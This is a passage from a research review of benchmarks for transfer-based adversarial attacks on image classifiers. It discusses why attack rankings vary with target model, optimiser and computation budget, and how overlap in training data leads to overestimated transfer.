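Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks depended on the target model. The attacks LinBP and SGM both change how gradients pass backwards through the substitute. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, LinBP beat SGM on VGG-16 by 91.5% to 85.4%, but SGM beat LinBP on the transformer ViT-B/16 by 13.4% to 9.5%. With 5,000 images, both differences are far too large to be sampling error. For every attack, at most 5.6% of the images fooled all 18 models.

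Li and colleagues found that rankings also depended on the optimiser. They measured the targets' accuracy under attack, averaged over ten substitutes, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. With a basic iterated optimiser, NAA, which attacks the substitute's internal features, reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. With a stronger optimiser that randomly alters the image at each step, NAA gave no improvement, as accuracy was 42.4% without it and 42.6% with it. The three best combinations of image alterations and optimiser scored 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%, a difference they rightly call marginal.

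Some apparent improvements come from extra computation. The IR, VT and TAIG attacks average many gradients at each step. When Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same number of gradient calculations and similar random image changes, the baselines did better. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and recommends comparing transfer attacks over equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues also improved a query-based baseline by giving it access to substitute models, which overturned another paper's claim to have beaten it.

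Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, which averaged 52.7% overall, compared with 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM and 36.3% for AI-FGTM. They attribute such results to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Selection on the test images may also contribute, but a bias of 3 or 4 points can't explain differences this large.

Two benchmarks got conflicting results when comparing VMI-FGSM with MI-FGSM. Both used a ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255. In Wang and colleagues' study, VMI-FGSM did better on all 12 other models, including VGG-16 (70.8% to 57.9%). In Yu and colleagues' study, it did worse on 16 of 17 other models, including VGG-16 (56.9% to 62.0%). The studies used 1,000 and 5,000 images, so sampling error can't account for the 18-point reversal on VGG-16. Filtering can't either, since both attacks fooled the ResNet-50 almost every time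 in both studies. That leaves differences in settings, code or model weights, none of which are covered by a confidence interval based only on images and targets.

All of these benchmarks also use substitutes and targets that share training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 earlier methods and find such overlap in most of them. They trained their own substitutes on images collected from the web, and conclude that shared data and knowledge of the target's labels lead researchers to overestimate transfer. In one test, they trained perturbation generators against substitutes with only two classes. The resulting attacks lowered the accuracy of independently trained targets by 10.7 to 20.5 points on average. Resampling the targets in a standard benchmark can't reveal this overestimate, because the attacker has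 the same advantage against every target in it.
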